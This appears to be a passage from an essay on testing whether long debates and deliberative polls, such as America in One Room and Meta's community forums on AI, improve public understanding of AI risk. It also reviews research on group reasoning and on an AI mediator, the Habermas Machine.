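Both experiments used written messages that nobody answered. No experiment in this section randomly assigned people to short or long debates about AI risk, so the main claim of people who favour long debates remains untested. The closest evidence concerns science fiction stories, COVID-19 and vaccines, and most of the exchanges lasted only minutes.

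Such a trial would not be especially hard to run. Two well-matched speakers could record a 20-minute debate and a two-hour debate on the same motion, and researchers could randomly assign people to watch one of them. A third group could spend two hours reading the same arguments, to separate the effect of debate from that of time spent on the subject. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* describes similar research on vaccination. Viewers watched staged television discussions, and the researchers varied how many advocates faced the deniers and whether viewers had received a warning.

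Researchers should ask for each person's p(doom), but they can't score it for accuracy. They could score knowledge of checkable facts, such as what surveys of AI researchers have found, and near-term forecasts once the results are in. They could also give each viewer an Ideological Turing Test, with judges who don't know which debate the viewer saw. Repeating the survey some months later would show which effects lasted.

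The trial would have to be larger than most of the judge experiments. It would need nearly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 65% accuracy from 60% on one true-or-false question. Asking everyone several questions would reduce that number. Researchers would also have to count the people who stopped watching, because people paid to finish a two-hour debate could learn a great deal from it while everyone else learned very little.

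## Deliberative polls and small-group discussion

In a deliberative poll, members of the public argue with one another and experts answer their questions. People who watch a two-hour debate, by contrast, never have to defend a view or answer an objection. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised deliberative polling in 1988. He thought people have little reason to study public questions when their opinion is one among millions, and would make more effort if it were one among a few hundred.

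### The steps of a deliberative poll

Organisers first survey a random sample of the public. They then invite the respondents to spend a weekend together and send them a briefing with the arguments for and against each proposal. A committee of people with different views checks the briefing for accuracy and balance.

At the event, the organisers randomly divide the participants into groups of about a dozen. A moderator makes sure that each group covers the arguments on both sides, without revealing their own opinion. Each group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, the participants privately fill in the original survey again. They never vote in front of each other or try to reach a joint decision, so they can change their minds without the others knowing. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without attending the event.

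According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have run more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Fishkin directed or advised all of them. He owns the trademark, and its fees support his centre's research. Most of the evidence therefore comes from people who want the method to succeed.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. NORC, a polling organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them and a control group of 844. Everyone rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) concentrates on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On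 each, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other.

Some opinions changed enormously:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented immigrants must go home before applying to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
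| Give every newborn a government bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

On 20 of the 26 proposals, Democrats and Republicans moved closer to each other, or ended up on the same side, more than the control group did. They also came to dislike each other less. On a 100-point scale, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6. In the control group it fell by 0.7, so the weekend appears to have added nearly 14 points. Republicans' rating of Democrats rose by slightly more.

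People who start at 0 or 10 can only move towards the middle, so some of them would have looked more moderate when asked again even without a discussion. The same was true of the control group, but the most extreme partisans in Dallas still moved significantly closer together than those in the control group on all 26 proposals.

Participants' changes in policy views mostly didn't last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that after ten months their average position had moved much of the way back, and the remaining shift was no longer clearly different from the control group's. Fishkin and his co-authors reply that a deliberative poll is meant to measure what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is a good answer if a government wants advice on a law, but it won't satisfy someone who hopes a weekend of discussion will permanently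 change how people think about AI.

The effect on voting seemed to last longer. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and his co-authors attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group, were more likely to think their political opinions were worth hearing, and ten months later knew more about which party controlled each house of Congress. This explanation is less certain than the figures, because nobody randomly assigned people to follow the campaign, and something else could have affected both their attention and their votes.

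### Deliberations about AI

Meta, which makes AI chatbots and AI glasses, has organised several deliberative polls with Fishkin's lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one from October 2023, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave. Meta chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. In a 2024 forum, people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses.

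The American participants learned what some terms meant, but not much about how the technology works:

| Share of Americans who answered correctly | 2023, before | 2023, after | 2025, before | 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI "hallucinations" are | 34% | 50% | 38% | 55% |
| What data language models learn from | 20% | 24% | 12% | 13% |
| How chatbots work (2023) or how AI models learn (2025) | 30% | 37% | 40% | 47% |

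After the 2025 event, fewer than half of the participants could identify the correct description of how models learn (last row). This should concern anyone planning a public deliberation on existential risk, because Yudkowsky and Soares's argument starts from how developers train AI. An organiser would need to spend much more time explaining how models learn before asking people to judge whether training could instil dangerous goals.

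Opinions about particular products changed more. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that opposition to glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically choose what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Of those 18 points, 9.4 came from a fall in "don't know" answers, 6.4 from people in the middle and 2.2 from supporters. On balance, the forum did more to help undecided people form an opinion than to change the minds of people who already had one.

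General opinion of AI improved in all ten national samples across the three forums. In India, the share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 71.3% to 83.1%, and among Americans in 2025 it rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. A critic of Meta might suspect that the briefings caused the improvement, but people may also have become more comfortable with AI after using it and talking about it. Although the control group should help show how much of the change was due to the event, the 2025 report compares it with the participants only before the event, to check that the two groups started out alike. Americans' starting opinion was also 11.6 points lower in 2025 than in 2023, a larger change than the gain over either weekend.

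Meta's sponsorship matters most for the choice of questions. Participants could reject any proposal about how the glasses should work or who should set the rules, but none of the proposals was about whether Meta should sell them. Writing for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) said that the company publishes the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them. Outsiders can therefore check the answers, but they can't learn what participants thought about questions that nobody asked. Malkin and Alnemr also describe deliberative projects commissioned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists Microsoft, PayPal and other companies as partners in a forum with 503 people in India and the United States.

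Other organisers have chosen public policy as the subject. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing. The participants were 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado. In Switzerland, a university centre used 7,000 random addresses to recruit 40 members for a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people write joint recommendations. The members made 20 proposals, which, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, centred on privacy, transparency and human control.

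None of these events was about existential risk. The closest in name was an "AI Risk Inquiry" whose members met for five weeks and agreed on recommendations by consensus. Its recommendations, listed in Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* (2026), begin with the water and energy that data centres use. People don't necessarily think of extinction when they hear "risk", as the University College London survey also found.

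In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang propose a global citizens' assembly on this subject. They compare the race between AI companies to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will settle for the hare. Similarly, a company or country might slow down if it could trust its rivals to do the same. Landemore and Tang think this trust requires inspections and a witness that all sides believe, and that an assembly independent of companies and governments could help where evaluators whom the companies engage could not.

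### Why discussion might improve reasoning

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in a 2011 paper and their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and for judging whether to be persuaded by them. If so, we should expect people to be lazy and biased when they produce reasons for their own views, but demanding when they evaluate someone else's. Talking to opponents should then help, because a person thinking alone would pile up reasons for what she already believes, while a group with different opinions would catch many of its members' mistakes.

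The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason invented in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other"? Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

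David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of the puzzle to American students in 1998. Only 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. The groups did more than copy their best member's answer. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, a group of six has a 43% chance (1 − 0.91^6) of including at least one of them, so copying would have let fewer than half the groups succeed. There were only 20 groups, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

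In a later experiment, Mercier and three colleagues tested the claim about laziness directly. They asked people to solve reasoning problems and explain their answers, then showed them one of their own explanations as if it were somebody else's. More than half of the people who didn't notice rejected the argument they had made a few minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong.

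These results don't depend on Mercier and Sperber being right about evolution, but they come from problems with a demonstrably correct answer, which a group member who sees it can prove to the others. Nobody can prove a p(doom) estimate this way. Even on questions with known answers, discussion doesn't always help. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, it made no difference to the judges who talked over an AI debate.

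### Objections to deliberation

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, argues that discussion often makes people more extreme. In 2005 he and two colleagues brought together about 60 people from two cities in Colorado, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to talk in small groups with others from their own city. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, the Boulder groups had generally become more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Sunstein says this happens because members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and because they adjust their views to fit in.

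Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll is designed to prevent both. Random assignment and the briefing supply arguments from each side, and the private survey reduces the pressure to conform. Their results in Dallas support this, but the reply doesn't cover discussion among people who chose to attend. At the Harvard event with Soares, 93% of the audience agreed beforehand that extinction from AI should be a global priority. If organisers had seated such an audience at random at tables of ten, everyone at about half of the tables (0.93^10) would already have agreed, so the organisers would have needed to recruit sceptics.

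The sample in a deliberative poll is also less random than the definition suggests. For the 2023 forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from panels that anyone can choose to join. A third were interested in taking part, and 39% of those invited did so. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't correct for differences in how interested people were in discussing chatbots for a weekend.

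Whoever writes the briefing may steer the result. America in One Room gives some reassurance, because participants moved left on four subjects and right on the economy, which a briefing with a simple party bias would be unlikely to produce. Fishkin and his co-authors also cite earlier polls in which people who received only the information barely changed their views. But a slanted briefing could still influence participants through the discussion that follows. For AI risk, people disagree even about what counts as balanced. A committee could give equal space to Yudkowsky and Pinker, or it could give most of the space to researchers whose estimates lie between theirs. Organisers could measure how much this choice matters by randomly assigning groups to one version or the other.

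Deliberation is expensive too. The nonprofit DemocracyNext estimates that organisers have run more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar events worldwide, but calls the process slow and hard to scale. Holding the discussions online removes the cost of travel and hotels, and software can replace the moderators. The Stanford lab's platform manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet people to talk and intervenes when someone is rude. In the 2025 forum, over 90% of participants agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part, but 20% thought it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. In Dallas, more than 90% had strongly disagreed that their human moderators did this.

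The hardest problem, as with debates, is that there is no known right answer against which to score opinions about AI risk. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, would avoid this by asking assemblies about values, such as how much risk a society should accept and for what benefits, and leaving technical diagnosis to specialists. That suits AI risk, because experts disagree so widely about the facts. An assembly could say what governments should do if the chance of catastrophe were 1%, and what if it were 20%, without deciding which figure is right.

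### AI as a mediator

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of the Habermas Machine, an AI system designed to help small groups find common ground, not just to moderate their discussions. It is named after the philosopher whose ideas also inspired the Discourse Quality Index. Each member of a group wrote down their opinion on a question about British public policy. One AI model then drafted several statements meant to win the whole group's support, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose a winning statement through a simulated election, the members criticised it, and the system wrote a revised version.

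Over 5,700 people took part in the research. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. A further trial with a representative British sample had similar results. The minority's criticisms also influenced the revised statements, so the system didn't just repeat the majority view.

But the members never spoke to each other, so they couldn't question each other's reasons, and Mercier and Sperber would expect most of the benefit to come from that questioning. The system also didn't check facts, so a group could unite behind a false statement. On AI risk, it might produce a statement that both a sceptic and a concerned person would sign, such as "companies should test their systems carefully", without bringing them any closer to agreement on what the results will be.

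Later discussion has been more cautious about what AI can add. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* summarises a workshop whose participants thought AI was less useful on subjects where people want opposing things. They heard that AI may help assemblies more by improving how people listen and reflect than by increasing the number who take part. They also discussed a safeguard from Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, which accepts an AI's summary of a citizen's experience only after the citizen has confirmed it. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern such tools.

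### What a public debate could copy

The voters in Dallas spent a whole weekend on five subjects. The basic schedule for each was 90 minutes in small groups and 90 minutes with the experts, so a debate about AI risk alone could fit into one long evening.

The small groups are probably the most valuable part to copy, since the briefing had so little effect on its own. After the opening statements, the audience could spend an hour at mixed tables, with each table agreeing on one question for the speakers. A table with both a sceptic and a worried listener is more likely to ask about a crux than the first person to reach the microphone. The two speakers could write the briefing together, each approving the account of their own view, which would amount to an Ideological Turing Test before the event. Private surveys could easily replace the vote that decides a winner.

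A popular event could have a proper control group at little cost. If 500 people apply for 300 seats, the organisers can allocate the seats by lottery and send the same surveys to the 200 who miss out. The results would apply only to the sort of people who want to attend a debate on AI, but they would show how the event affected those people's opinions and knowledge, which neither the Toronto vote nor the Harvard survey could show.

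A representative sample is much harder to copy, because organisers have to find people who would never buy a ticket and persuade them to take part. Viewers of a recorded debate also aren't questioned by someone who disagrees with them. A podcast host could offer listeners online groups with automated moderation, but mostly those already interested enough to argue would join.
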